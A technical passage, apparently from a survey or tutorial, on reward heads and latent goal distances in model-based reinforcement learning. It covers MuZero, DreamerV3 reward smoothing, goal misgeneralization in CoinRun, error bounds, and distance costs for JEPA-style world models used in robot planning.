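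The latent might contain the ball's position even when the decoded pictures omit it, in a form that the decoder never learned to draw, because a few missing pixels barely increase the decoder's loss. The decoder's errors also changed the latent during training, so these pictures show a modified MuZero that was pushed more than the original to keep visual detail. An earlier study, *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), likewise found that a reconstruction loss made MuZero's model more faithful without fundamentally changing what planning contributed.

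In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested without decoders whether the model predicts rewards correctly, as its training is meant to ensure. They trained 30 agents each on two simple control problems, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on Breakout. They then compared the total reward the model predicted for a given sequence of actions with the total from the real environment. Predictions one or two steps ahead were nearly perfect. Errors grew with the length of the sequence, even for the agent's own behaviour, so the model was not fully value equivalent for the policy that had produced its training data.

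The errors were larger for actions that the agent rarely took. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models saved early in training also gave inaccurate estimates for the better policies that the same agent reached later. A search can't find a good strategy if the model underestimates its value.

He and colleagues then tested MuZero's search without its usual policy prior, a network that directs the search toward promising moves. They used a prior that treated all moves alike, and estimated the value of positions by random play inside the model. In Cart Pole the search still worked to some extent, though much worse than with the true rules of the game. In Lunar Lander and Breakout it failed completely. With the usual prior restored, the search kept to familiar actions, for which the model's reward predictions were more accurate.

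These results cover three small deterministic environments, and He and colleagues caution that the findings may not extend to agents with additional losses, which would include TD-MPC2 and Dreamer. For MuZero, the results mean that a good score is evidence about the model and the prior together. If an engineer gave the same model a new reward, the best plans would often involve actions that the old policy rarely took, and the prior would steer the search away from them.

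## Finding and correcting errors in a reward head

Mistakes in a reward head become part of the agent's objective. Some heads never learn the reward. Others learn something that coincided with the reward in training, such as a robot arm hovering over a bin. A head can also be accurate on latents encoded from real frames but inaccurate on the imagined latents it scores during policy training or planning. In each case the engineer sees only that the agent performs badly, but the problems need different fixes, and the wrong fix can make things worse.

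### Rewards the head never learned

Many tasks give a reward only at the moment of success. *DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) found that such rewards are surprisingly hard to predict, even for DreamerV3. In one example, a robot pushes a block into a bin and gets a large reward only on the step when the block first touches the bin. The camera frames just before and just after look almost the same, and a person watching the video would struggle to identify the exact step.

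They blame the loss. Suppose a reward of 1 arrives at step 4, and training penalises the squared error at every step:

| What the head predicts | Total squared error |
|---|---|
| 1 at step 4 | 0 |
| 1 at step 5, one step late | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| 0 at every step | 1 |
| 0.5 at steps 4 and 5 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 |
| 0.1 at each of ten steps, including step 4 | 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.9 |

Predicting the reward one step late gives twice the loss of never predicting it, so a head that can't time the reward does better by leaving it out. An ideal learner would do better still by spreading its prediction over the plausible steps, with the predictions still adding up to 1 (last two rows). But when ten steps look alike, spreading lowers the loss only from 1 to 0.9, which is a weak incentive, and the heads that Lee and colleagues plotted mostly missed the sparse rewards.

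DreamerV3's buckets cope with rewards of very different sizes, but they don't solve the timing problem. In a test on a simulated robot desk, rewards remained hard to predict with squared or absolute error too, and absolute error did the most damage. (With absolute error, splitting the guess over two steps costs 1, exactly as much as predicting nothing.)

The agents failed at the points where the reward head's predictions were wrong. In RoboDesk, a robot desk environment, the agent had to push a block into a bin, then push another off the table, then press a green button, for a reward of 300 each. The head didn't reliably detect when the second task was completed, and the policy got stuck after the first. In Earthmoving, a simulated wheel loader has to tip rocks into a truck. The head missed the reward for tipping, and the policy often dropped the rocks outside the truck. In Crafter, a two-dimensional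 game similar to Minecraft, the agent earns 1 point the first time it reaches each of 22 achievements, and the head missed most of these rewards.

Making the head larger had almost no effect on RoboDesk. Showing it more successes helped, but the agent still learned more slowly than with the remedy that Lee and colleagues proposed, which changes the training target. When a new episode arrives, DreamSmooth spreads each reward over neighbouring steps before storing it:

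r̃ₜ = Σᵢ fᵢ · rₜ₊ᵢ, where the weights fᵢ add up to 1

With uniform smoothing over nine steps, a reward of 1 becomes nine rewards of 1/9. A head that predicts these rewards one step late now has a total squared error of 2/81, which is lower than the 9/81 for a head that predicts no reward. Smoothing with a Gaussian or uniform curve clearly improved DreamerV3 on RoboDesk, Earthmoving and a task in which a robot hand turns a block.

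Crafter was the exception. Smoothing improved reward prediction on 15 of the 19 achievements that the agents reached, yet agents with Gaussian or uniform smoothing played worse than plain DreamerV3. Lee and colleagues attribute this to false positives, where the head predicts a reward but the true reward is zero. A symmetric curve moves part of each reward to steps before the event, so the head learns to predict reward in situations that usually lead to an achievement, whether or not the agent goes on to reach it. They tested this explanation with one-sided curves. Spreading the reward only onto later steps worked best, followed by the symmetric curve, then spreading it only onto earlier steps. Spreading reward onto later steps also provably leaves the best policy unchanged, provided that the state includes the agent's history.

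Smoothing can't help if the recordings contain no successes. In *Active Exploration for Robotic Manipulation* (Schneider, Belousov and colleagues, 2022), a robot had to push a ball up a tilted table to a target zone. The robot didn't know where the zone was, and there was a reward only inside it. The planner added a bonus for actions likely to be informative about the dynamics and the reward, so that the robot would keep exploring before it had found any reward.

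### A correct head that gives the planner no direction

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SLOPE* that a sparse reward head can be perfectly accurate and still useless to a planner. If the goal lies beyond the planning horizon, the correct reward prediction is 0 for every candidate plan. TD-MPC2 keeps the best-scoring candidates and averages them, with more weight on higher scores. When all scores are equal, it keeps a random subset of candidates, and their average is noise. The value estimate at the end of each plan could break the tie, but when successes are rare, these estimates also tend to be low and flat.

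SLOPE trains the head on a denser target, using an older technique called potential-based reward shaping:

r̃ = r + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the next state, γ is the discount, and the potential Φ is any bounded score of states. Over a long episode, all the potentials cancel except the starting state's, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the best policy doesn't change. SLOPE uses the agent's own value estimate as the potential.

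Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and γ is 0.9. The value is 1 when the goal is one step away, 0.9 at two steps, 0.81 at three and 0.729 at four. From three steps away, a step towards the goal gets a shaped reward of 0.9 × 0.9 − 0.81 = 0. Standing still gets 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.81 = −0.081, and a step away gets 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81, or about −0.154. The original reward was 0 for all three moves, but the shaped reward ranks them immediately.

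Value estimates start out too low when success is rare, so SLOPE trains them with an asymmetric loss that favours the upper range of possible returns. Li, Wang and colleagues report gains over strong baselines on more than 30 simulated tasks and on real robots. Their guarantee about the best policy applies only to a fixed potential, but SLOPE's potential changes throughout training. Over a short plan, the shaping terms add up to the discounted potential of the last state minus the potential of the first. The planner could therefore favour plans that end in a state with an overestimated potential, unless the value estimate at the end of the plan corrects for it.

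### Rewarding a correlate of the goal

A head can predict every recorded reward and still have learned the wrong thing. The best-known experiments on this use CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left and a coin lies at the far right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that received a reward of 10 for the coin and 0 for everything else. When the experimenters moved the coin to random reachable places at test time, the agents still ran competently to the end of the level and often missed the coin.

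More training of the same kind doesn't help, but varying the levels does. In *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent trained on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps and still headed right, because "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in all of those levels. Agents failed less often as the experimenters randomised the coin's position in a larger share of the training levels. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training was enough for the agent to collect them anywhere at test time.

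None of these agents had a world model or a reward head. There appears to be no published experiment that trains a world model with a reward head and then tests what the head rewards once a correlation from training is broken. CoinRun is the closest case, and it shows that training can produce an agent that pursues something correlated with the goal instead of the goal itself. It can't show where the error would be in an agent like Dreamer. The head might predict reward for reaching the end wall, or the head might be correct and the policy might never have learned to look for the coin. An engineer could tell these apart by encoding a frame of the level's end with the coin removed and checking the head's prediction.

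Stronger evidence about the reward function itself comes from systems that learn it from preferences between pairs of behaviours. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) compared policies trained on a learned reward with policies trained on the true one, for a million iterations each. The learned reward predicted held-out preferences about as well as the ones it had trained on, in some cases with over 99% accuracy. But the policies trained on it did very badly by the true reward, and the learned reward scored them above policies that were better. The optimisation had therefore worked, but the reward function was wrong. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this reward confusion and links it to the CoinRun result.

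The direct remedy is to add situations in which the goal and the correlate do not occur together, with correct rewards. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proposes a training method that does not require the designer to know the correlate in advance, but it assumes that the agent can train in these situations once they are identified and that the reward there is reliable. A game can supply both the situations and a reliable reward, but for a task like "put the red block in the bin", someone has to think of the case where the block hangs over the rim and decide whether it counts.

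An alternative in *CoinRun* uses no new rewards. The agent keeps explicit candidate reward functions, selects one, and trains on its own estimate of that reward in levels where the coin has been moved. This retraining took 100,000 steps, 0.05% of the original training, which suggests that the agent kept its skills and only its goal needed to change. But the original rewards fit "get the coin" and "go right" equally well, so choosing between them requires other information.

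Refitting the head won't help if the latent state omits the coin. A probe for the coin's position would reveal this before anyone spends money on new labels.

### Right on encoded frames, wrong on imagined latents

DreamerV3's reward head trains on encoded latents, but the actor learns from the rewards it predicts for imagined latents. Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, used a small video game called Shooter to show why the difference matters. A ship fires bullets at targets, and a bullseye earns 20 points and causes a distinctive explosion. The example model predicts each pixel from the surrounding 7 by 5 patch, which is too small to show the bullet under the target. After a bullseye, the model therefore produces a garbled explosion that never occurs in the real game.

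The head can't learn the value of this garbled image from recordings of the game, because the image appears in none of them. Even a reward function that is perfect on every real state could assign it any value. For planning, the best value is 20, because the image stands for a bullseye. That value is specific to this flawed model, so the head has to learn it from the model's own output.

Talvitie turned this into a bound on how far the model's estimate of a plan's return can be from the truth. Start the real environment and the model in the same state, and give both the same actions. At step t, let s be the real state and z the model's state. Then

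error in return ≤ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ · E|R(s, a) − R̂(z, a)|

where R is the true reward and R̂ is the head's prediction. A garbled image adds nothing to the sum if the head gives it the reward that the real event earned. This bound is tighter than the usual one, which treats every wrong state as the worst possible reward error. The proof requires a deterministic environment and actions chosen without looking at the current state.

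In current models, the wrong states may look plausible. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) studied the kind of world model that Dreamer uses on four simulated control tasks, with 50-step rollouts from 1,000 starting states for each trained model. When rollouts started from unfamiliar states, the predictor tended to pull them back towards familiar regions of latent space, while the real environment went elsewhere. If the agent usually did well in those regions, the model predicted returns that were too high.

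Engineers often train several predictors and treat disagreement between them as a warning sign. Here the disagreement shrank as the rollout reached familiar states, even though the prediction was wrong. Berger and colleagues caution that their pictures of this pull toward familiar states are qualitative.

### What reward and prediction errors cost

Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, separate the damage done by the head from the damage done by the predictor. Let ε_rew be the head's largest error on any state and action, and ε_dyn the predictor's largest one-step error. For a fixed policy, the gap between its real and imagined returns is at most

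ε_rew / (1 − γ) + ε_dyn · γL_r(1 + L_π) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π))]

L_f, L_r and L_π are Lipschitz constants for the dynamics, the reward and the policy. Each limits how much the function's output can change when its input changes by a given amount. With γ = 0.9, L_f = 0.5 and L_r = L_π = 1, the bound multiplies the reward head's error by 10 and the predictor's error by 180.

The bound holds only if γL_f(1 + L_π) is below 1. With DreamerV3's discount of 0.997, nearby situations must hardly ever drift apart under the policy. Many robot tasks probably fail this condition, since a tiny difference in where a gripper closes can determine whether it holds the block. The bound held in all 525 cases that Timor and colleagues tested, but it was typically about 65 times larger than the actual gap.

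They then ask how to divide a data budget between transitions, which train the predictor, and reward labels, which train the head. In a synthetic environment, ten times more data cut the reward error about ninefold and the prediction error by only about 22%. The best split under the bound is

N_dyn / N_rew = (α/β) · M · (c_rew/c_dyn) · (ε_dyn/ε_rew)

where N is the number of samples of each type, c is the cost of one sample, α and β are the rates at which the prediction and reward errors fall with more data, and M is a multiplier built from the discount and the Lipschitz constants. The split shifts towards reward labels when labels get cheaper, when the agent discounts the future more heavily, or when the learned models respond more smoothly. These directions are the useful part. On one benchmark, calculating M from the Lipschitz constants gave ratios that were typically almost 2,000 times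 too high. Measured sensitivities gave much better ratios, but Timor and colleagues concede that measuring them may be impractical at scale.

Results on noisy rewards help in deciding what quality of labels to buy. If each reward has random error that averages to zero, a simple policy-learning method still moves the policy in the right direction on average. More rollouts reduce this noise, but they don't remove systematic error. A trained, frozen head makes systematic errors, because it gives the same wrong reward every time for the same latent. In episodes of fixed length, an error that is the same everywhere would be harmless, so the damage comes from errors that depend on what the agent does.

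Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, derive a similar split of planning loss for models that predict networks of connected items. The head's own error adds at most a fixed amount of loss per step, while the loss from prediction error can grow faster than the length of the plan.

### Training the head on the latents it will score

By Talvitie's argument, a reward head should be trained on the same kind of latents it will later score. The same applies to a goal cost, where researchers have measured the effect on planning. To do this for a reward head, an engineer runs the predictor on the actions in a recording and trains the head to output the recorded rewards from the imagined latents. MuZero's training does something similar. So does *Learning Latent State Spaces for Planning through Reward Prediction* (2019), which trains its encoder, predictor and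 head entirely on errors in rewards predicted several steps ahead.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Perception into Imagination*, added the rule to a DreamerV3 agent and measured its effect separately. They rolled the predictor 15 steps ahead along the recorded actions, starting from every fourth step of a recording, and trained the head on the results. This extra loss changed only the head, and they kept the usual loss on encoded latents. They tested it in mazes where the agent has to return to landmarks it can no longer see. Every agent in the table has an explicit memory of landmark locations, but the reward head can read that memory directly during imagination only in the last row. The table gives the change in average return, with 95% intervals.

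| Change | Memory Maze 9 × 9 | Memory Maze 13 × 13 | MiniWorld 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the extra loss | +0.57 (−1.55 to 2.70) | −4.39 (−8.16 to −0.61) | +2.74 (1.16 to 4.33) |
| Then give the head the memory | +5.51 (4.46 to 6.57) | +11.39 (7.89 to 14.89) | +1.00 (−0.04 to 2.03) |

On its own, the extra loss made no clear difference in one maze, hurt in another and helped in the third. A plausible reason is that the imagined latent often didn't contain the landmark's position, so the head could only learn an average over cases it couldn't tell apart. The pull that Berger and colleagues describe would cause the same trouble, because if an imagined latent looks like success when the real episode was failing, training on it also lowers the head's prediction for real successes. Li, Tian and colleagues didn't train an agent with the memory link but without the loss, so their experiment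 doesn't show whether the loss is needed once the head has the memory.

The memory also had to be updated as the agent moved in imagination. When the head instead read a fixed landmark position, returns fell by 5.10 in the smaller Memory Maze and by 15.15 in MiniWorld.

Some current systems still train the head only on encoded frames. To adapt robot policies, *Dream to Remember* (2026) trains one success classifier per task on encoded demonstrations, freezes it and uses its output as the reward on imagined latents. A rollout ends once the classifier is more than 90% confident of success, so the policy can't collect reward after the task is done. A false positive would also end the rollout, as an apparent success. The researchers didn't train a reward model for a second world model, A2World, because they judged its predictions too inaccurate to optimise a policy inside it.

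### Where to look first in a failing agent

The cheapest checks use recordings that the engineer already has, and each is easier to interpret once the one before it has passed.

1. Run the head on encoded frames from held-out episodes and plot its predictions against the rewards it trained on, smoothed or shaped if the method changes them. Look separately at the steps where a reward arrived. If one step in a thousand pays, a head that always predicts zero is right 99.9% of the time. If rewards are missing, check that the training data contain enough successes, then try smoothing onto later steps.
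2. Roll the predictor along the recorded actions from the same episodes and compare the head's predictions with the same rewards one, five and fifteen steps ahead. If only the later ones are wrong, fit a fresh head to the imagined latents. If the fresh head fails as well, the latents have lost the information, and the predictor or its memory needs work.
3. If the agent plans, print the scores of its candidate plans. If they are nearly all equal, the head may be correct and the reward too sparse for the length of the plan, which is the case that shaping addresses.
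4. Record the agent's own attempts and some known good ones, and have the head score the encoded frames of both. If the good attempts score higher, the problem is probably in the planner, the policy or the critic. If the agent's bad attempts score higher, the head is rewarding a correlate. Find out what the bad attempts have in common, stage scenes that separate it from the goal, and label those.

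Developers should wait to make the world model larger or more accurate until the reward head has passed the last check. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains that if the reward model is systematically biased, a better transition model helps the agent plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

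## Setting a goal with an image and measuring distance to it

A reward head needs labelled experience for each new task. An engineer whose world model was trained without rewards can avoid this labelling by photographing the desired outcome and having the planner get as close to it as possible. The objective is the distance between the predicted latent state and the photograph's latent state, so the engineer can change the task by changing the photograph.

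### From picture to plan

1. Encode the goal image once to get the goal latent, z_g.
2. Encode the current camera frame and run several hundred candidate action sequences through the predictor.
3. Score each candidate by the distance between its last imagined latent, ẑ, and z_g. This score is the latent goal cost.
4. Narrow the candidates down with CEM, execute all or part of the best plan, then encode a new frame and plan again.

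Two distances are common, each added up over all the numbers i in the latent:

L1 distance: C = Σᵢ |ẑᵢ − z_g,ᵢ|

Squared distance: C = Σᵢ (ẑᵢ − z_g,ᵢ)²

The choice of distance can change the plan. Suppose each latent has two numbers, and one candidate misses the goal by 3 and 0 while another misses it by 2 and 2. The first candidate is closer by L1 distance (3 against 4), but the second is closer by squared distance (8 against 9). Since nobody knows what the numbers stand for, designers tend to reuse whichever distance they trained the predictor with.

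Comparing latents with a goal image is older than these planners. In 2018, Ashvin Nair, Vitchyr Pong and colleagues used it to train a policy, in a method called reinforcement learning with imagined goals (RIG). They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short latent vector and then reconstructs the image from it. The reward was the negative distance between the latent of the current image and that of the goal image:

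r = −‖e(o) − e(o_goal)‖

where e is the encoder. For practice, the agent drew random latents from the autoencoder's own distribution and tried to reach them, so nobody had to supply goal pictures during training. RIG had no predictor, and the policy learned from real attempts. If the autoencoder keeps training along the way, the reward for the same image changes too.

### Frozen encoders and encoders trained from scratch

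DINO-WM (Gaoyue Zhou, Hengkai Pan, Yann LeCun and Lerrel Pinto, 2025) uses DINOv2, an encoder that other researchers had already trained on about 142 million images. It keeps DINOv2 frozen and trains only a predictor on recorded robot or simulator experience. Freezing the encoder prevents it from collapsing but also from adapting to the task. DINOv2 also describes each image with many vectors, which makes planning slow.

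LeWorldModel trains its encoder from scratch and represents each frame as one vector. Maes and colleagues report that it plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM. It did better than DINO-WM on Push-T and on Reacher, a task with a two-jointed arm. DINO-WM did better in TwoRoom and slightly better at moving a cube in a simulated 3D scene, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of encoder gives the better distance.

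Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, applied the frozen-encoder approach to physical robots. They trained an encoder on over a million hours of internet video by having the network predict the features of hidden parts of each clip. They then froze the encoder and trained a predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of recordings of a Franka robot arm. The recordings had no rewards or task labels and included failed attempts. The encoder turns each frame into a 16 by 16 grid of vectors with 1,408 numbers each, so the L1 distance to the goal adds up about 360,000 absolute differences.

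The model ran on Franka arms in two labs that had contributed no training data, with a single low-resolution camera. The planner looked one step ahead, evaluated 800 candidate actions in each of ten rounds and executed one action of at most about 13 cm before planning again. Each executed action took 16 seconds to compute. The table gives success rates over 20 trials, ten in each lab. Octo, a policy trained to imitate demonstrations, also received goal images.

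| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Reach while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Reach while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick and place a box | 65% | 10% |

The cup's pick-and-place rate is higher than its grasp rate, even though pick-and-place includes grasping. The counts are 16 and 13 successes, a difference that could easily be chance, so small gaps in the table mean little.

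Assran and colleagues name three limits. First, the model has to infer the direction of the arm's coordinate axes from the image, and the robot's base is often out of view. They tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. Second, planning far ahead is difficult because prediction errors accumulate over long rollouts and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length. A planner that looks one step ahead can only make moves that immediately bring the picture closer to the goal image, so pick-and-place needed intermediate images of the grasp and of the object near its destination. Third, people giving a robot a task outside a laboratory may find it more natural to describe the goal in a sentence than to provide an image.

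### Scaling the predictor

In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) removed the intermediate images and tested how much a larger predictor helps. They kept a newer version of the same encoder frozen and trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on 23 datasets from 12 kinds of robot. The planner minimised the L1 distance to one image of the final state.

They measured the average L1 error L of a nine-step rollout on unfamiliar scenes, and fitted it to the training compute C, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs):

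L(C) = E + A · C^(α − γ ln C)

E is the error that remains however much compute is added, and A, α and γ are fitted constants. The curve, fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters, predicted the errors of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models to within 0.0006 on real-robot data and 0.0014 in simulation. The fitted values of E were about 0.2 and 0.17 respectively, and the largest models' errors are already close to them. Further gains would probably need more varied data.

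In simulated kitchens, the planner gained abilities as compute increased. It could move the arm to a pose shown in an image at about 10²⁰ FLOPs and carry an object at 3 × 10²⁰. It learned to get around an obstacle between 10²¹ and 10²², and began to push objects towards a target at around 10²². On the obstacle task, smaller models often beat larger ones until the researchers trained the predictor on rollouts of ten steps instead of two.

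On a real Franka arm, the 8-billion-parameter model succeeded in 67% of grasps, 50% of lifts and 27% of pick-and-place attempts, compared with 60%, 30% and 21% for the model half its size. Zholus and colleagues also ran π0.5, a policy that takes written instructions. It completed 53% of pick-and-place tasks but no lifts, perhaps because verbs like "lift" are rare in its training data, which would not matter for a goal given as an image.

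RoboJEPA's scaling law shows how accurately a model can predict the latent that the planner compares with the goal, but not whether that comparison ranks situations correctly. Even with a perfect predictor, the planner would still use the same distance formula, which could rank them wrongly.

### Why the distance misleads

Planners compare latents rather than raw pixels because pixel distance mostly measures large objects such as the robot arm. But using latent distance assumes that situations closer to the goal have latents closer to the goal latent, and vice versa. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on LeWorldModel, starting with TwoRoom.

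The start and goal frames came from the same recorded episode, always in different rooms, and the agent had twice as many steps as the recording had needed. It succeeded if it came within 16 pixels of the goal. With squared distance as the cost, it reached 91% of goals 25 steps away, 66% at 50 steps and 27% at 75. In every failure, the agent got stuck in some region.

To find out why, they placed the dot at each of 1,882 permitted positions on a grid, encoded the images and calculated the cost of each one for a given goal. The cost maps had a low-cost basin around the goal, as expected, but the cost rose sharply a short distance away, and there were other low-cost regions farther off that were not connected to the goal. In three failures that they mapped, the agent stopped 93, 109 and 83 pixels from the goal, measured along the shortest route through the doorway, at positions with costs among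 the lowest 5%, 30% and 3% on the map. One of the three agents stopped in a low-cost pocket right beside the doorway.

They also tested, for one goal, whether the cost ranked positions by the length of the shortest route to the goal. The rank correlation, which would be 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.91 for positions within 12 pixels of the goal but −0.17 over the whole map. On Reacher, Push-T and the cube task, the typical cost also rose with physical distance only over a short range, then levelled off. This may be why V-JEPA 2-AC could reach nearby arm positions so reliably, although nobody ran the same test on its latents.

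The latents still contained the dot's position. You et al. applied three methods that draw a flat map of the points using only each point's nearest neighbours. All three recovered the layout of the two rooms, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.92 between map distances and true distances. Two other methods, which use overall straight-line distances, placed the rooms on top of each other.

Their explanation is that the latents lie near a curved surface, or manifold, inside the 192-dimensional space. On a strip of paper rolled into a spiral, two dots on neighbouring turns are close in a straight line but far apart along the paper. Squared distance uses the straight line, so it's reliable only between points so close that the surface between them is almost flat.

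### A cost measured along the latents

You and colleagues replaced the squared distance with a neighbourhood-graph cost, which estimates the length of the route along the surface. Before any planning, they:

1. encode 5,000 random frames from the training data, each of which becomes a point in the graph;
2. connect two points if each is among the other's 15 nearest, and give the connection a length equal to the straight-line distance between them;
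3. calculate the shortest path D between every pair of points.

During planning, they attach the imagined latent and the goal latent to the four nearest graph points each, and take the shortest total route:

C = min over i, j of [ ‖ẑ − vᵢ‖ + Dᵢⱼ + ‖vⱼ − z_g‖ ]

where vᵢ is one of the four points near the imagined latent and vⱼ one of the four near the goal. If the two latents are already within each other's neighbourhood, the cost is simply the straight-line distance. Nothing in the encoder or predictor changes, and planning takes at most 7% longer.

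At the farthest goals, success rose from 27% to 95% in TwoRoom, from 81% to 100% on Reacher, from 35% to 51% on the cube task and from 13% to 28% on Push-T. By comparison, searching with four times as many CEM candidates raised success with the squared distance by at most 3.2 percentage points.

Most of the improvement came from measuring distance along the graph. The graph could also have helped by keeping the planner close to latents seen in training, where predictions are more reliable, so a control experiment kept the same graph points but replaced the path lengths between them with straight-line distances. TwoRoom success at the farthest goals was then only 41%, and on the cube and Push-T tasks this version did slightly worse than the plain squared distance.

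### Separating cost errors from prediction errors

When a planner fails, the cause may be either the predictor or the cost. You et al. separated the two by giving the planner an oracle predictor that is never wrong. For each candidate plan, they ran the actions in a copy of the simulator and encoded the resulting frame, so any remaining failure can't be a prediction error. Each row of the table gives success rates on one set of 100 start and goal pairs.

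| Task and goal distance | Squared, learned predictor | Squared, exact predictions | Graph, learned predictor | Graph, exact predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, 25 steps | 92% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| TwoRoom, 75 steps | 24% | 19% | 94% | 100% |
| Cube, 100 steps | 31% | 38% | 50% | 74% |
| Push-T, 50 steps | 43% | 58% | 61% | 84% |
| Push-T, 100 steps | 14% | 13% | 28% | 36% |

In TwoRoom, the squared distance accounts for nearly all the failures, and exact predictions made them more frequent. At 25 steps, 16 pairs failed with exact predictions, and the learned predictor solved 11 of them. In those 11, the agent with exact predictions stopped beside the doorway, typically 50 pixels from the goal. From there, the true squared distance rises before it falls, so any small advance increases it. A plausible explanation is that errors in the learned predictor sometimes made the distance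 after an advance look smaller than it was, which got the agent past the rise by luck. An engineer looking only at success rates might therefore conclude that improving the predictor was a mistake.

On the cube and Push-T tasks, the cost and the predictor both contribute to failures, and fixing both still leaves many. You et al. suspect that contact explains the remaining failures. A gripper can lift a cube it has closed on but not one a few millimetres away, yet the two situations look almost the same and may have neighbouring latents. Their graph also gives every route the same length in both directions, although pushing a block into a corner is much easier than getting it out.

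The graph can also have errors. A graph built from 2,500 frames instead of 5,000 had a single connection that crossed the wall in TwoRoom, and success at the farthest goals was 73% instead of 96%. Using fewer frames may have had other effects, but the five graph variants that did much worse were the five with connections through the wall. Such a connection is easy to spot in TwoRoom by plotting the graph on the floor plan, but most real tasks have no floor plan. All the test goals also came from recordings that the world model had trained on, so the results don't show how the graph handles a goal photograph unlike anything in the graph. Other groups learn a distance from the time between frames, or retrain the encoder so that straight-line distance follows progress.

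### What a goal image over-specifies

A goal photograph of the red block in the bin also specifies the arm's pose and other details that don't matter, and these can affect the measured distance more than the block does.

Common benchmarks partly hide this problem. In the Push-T test that You et al. used, success requires both the pusher and the block to be within 20 pixels of their positions in the goal image, so matching the pusher's position is part of the task. Success in the cube task depends only on the cube's position, although the goal image also specifies the gripper's position.

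Zholus and colleagues avoided the conflict in their simulated pushing task by using the same arm pose in the start and goal images, so only the object differed. This is also useful when taking goal photographs. But an arm that stays still then already matches the goal image in everything except the object, so the planner must predict that lowering the arm, pushing and returning will produce a closer match. None of their models succeeded until about 10²² FLOPs of training, even though any movement of the object towards its target counted as success.

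Lighting and background are different because the robot usually can't change them. If they affect only their own part of the latent, they add the same amount to every candidate's cost, and the ranking stays the same. The danger is a latent that mixes them with the things that matter. Let b be the number that tracks the block's position, and suppose that dimmer light shifts it by δ. The cost is then

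(b + δ − b_g)²

which is lowest at b = b_g − δ. The planner puts the block in the wrong place, and the cost there is zero.

It is unclear how often this happens in practice. LeWorldModel's success rate on Push-T dropped sharply when the background colour changed, which shows that appearance matters, but a success rate can't show whether the encoder, the predictor or the distance failed. Benchmarks that take start and goal frames from the same episode don't test for this problem, because the lighting, camera and background match exactly. On their real robot, Zholus and colleagues recorded each goal image by running a predefined arm motion and placing the object in the grasping position by hand, so they had to do much of the task to specify it.

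### When actions change little of the picture

The goal latent may also leave out the object. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (Strohm, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) introduces SLIM, a benchmark in which a small disc has to push one of several small objects into a coloured zone. LeWorldModel solved 98% of the paper's Push-T trials but only 3 of 1,200 trials on SLIM.

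The encoder had discarded the disc and the objects. A probe trained to find the disc from the latent was off by 163 pixels on average in a 512-pixel-wide frame, nearly the same as the error of about 165 pixels from always guessing the average position. The goal latent therefore contained almost nothing about the goal. The cost of 1,000 random action sequences varied by about 0.1%, so the planner had no useful way to choose between them.

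The cause is the training loss. If actions change only a tiny part of each frame, an encoder can ignore that part and its next latent will still be easy to predict. LeWorldModel's Gaussian penalty forces the latents to spread out, but they can spread out by representing the unchanging layout of each scene.

Strohm and colleagues doubled the objects' radius, but the model still failed in all 400 trials because the disc rarely moved the objects. They then made the objects lighter and the disc larger and faster, which raised the share of the frame that changes per step from 0.35% to 1.65%. With these changes, the unmodified training method reached 53% of goals.

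Replacing the trained encoder with a small, frozen version of DINOv2 raised success only slightly, to 5%. A trainable layer still compressed the features to 192 numbers, and it may have dropped information about the objects. DINO-WM plans with many more numbers per image, so this result may not apply to it.

An additional training loss worked better. A small network is trained to predict the action taken between two successive latents, so the encoder must keep information about whatever the actions affect. With this loss, success on SLIM rose to 35%. The model solved 99% of the scenes on the easiest level, where the disc only has to reach a zone, 24% of the medium pushing scenes, 16% of the hard ones and none of the hardest.

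An engineer can check for this failure before planning by feeding many random actions into the predictor from the same starting latent. The check is the ratio of how much the predicted latents differ from one another to how far they move. Strohm and colleagues trained 28 configurations, and every one with a ratio below about 0.05 failed to plan. Above that threshold, success ranged from 1% to 83%, so passing the check does not ensure that planning will work well.

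Even the repaired model had trouble when the goal picture showed the end of a long push. When the researchers gave the planner three pictures in turn (the disc behind the object, the object halfway, and the object in the zone), success rose from 27% to 62% on medium pushing scenes and from 16% to 55% on hard ones. Rollouts to a nearby picture are shorter and accumulate less error, and the latent distance is most reliable close to its goal. But someone has to choose the steps and supply a picture of each one.

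## Learning a distance that counts steps: temporal, contrastive and quasimetric rewards

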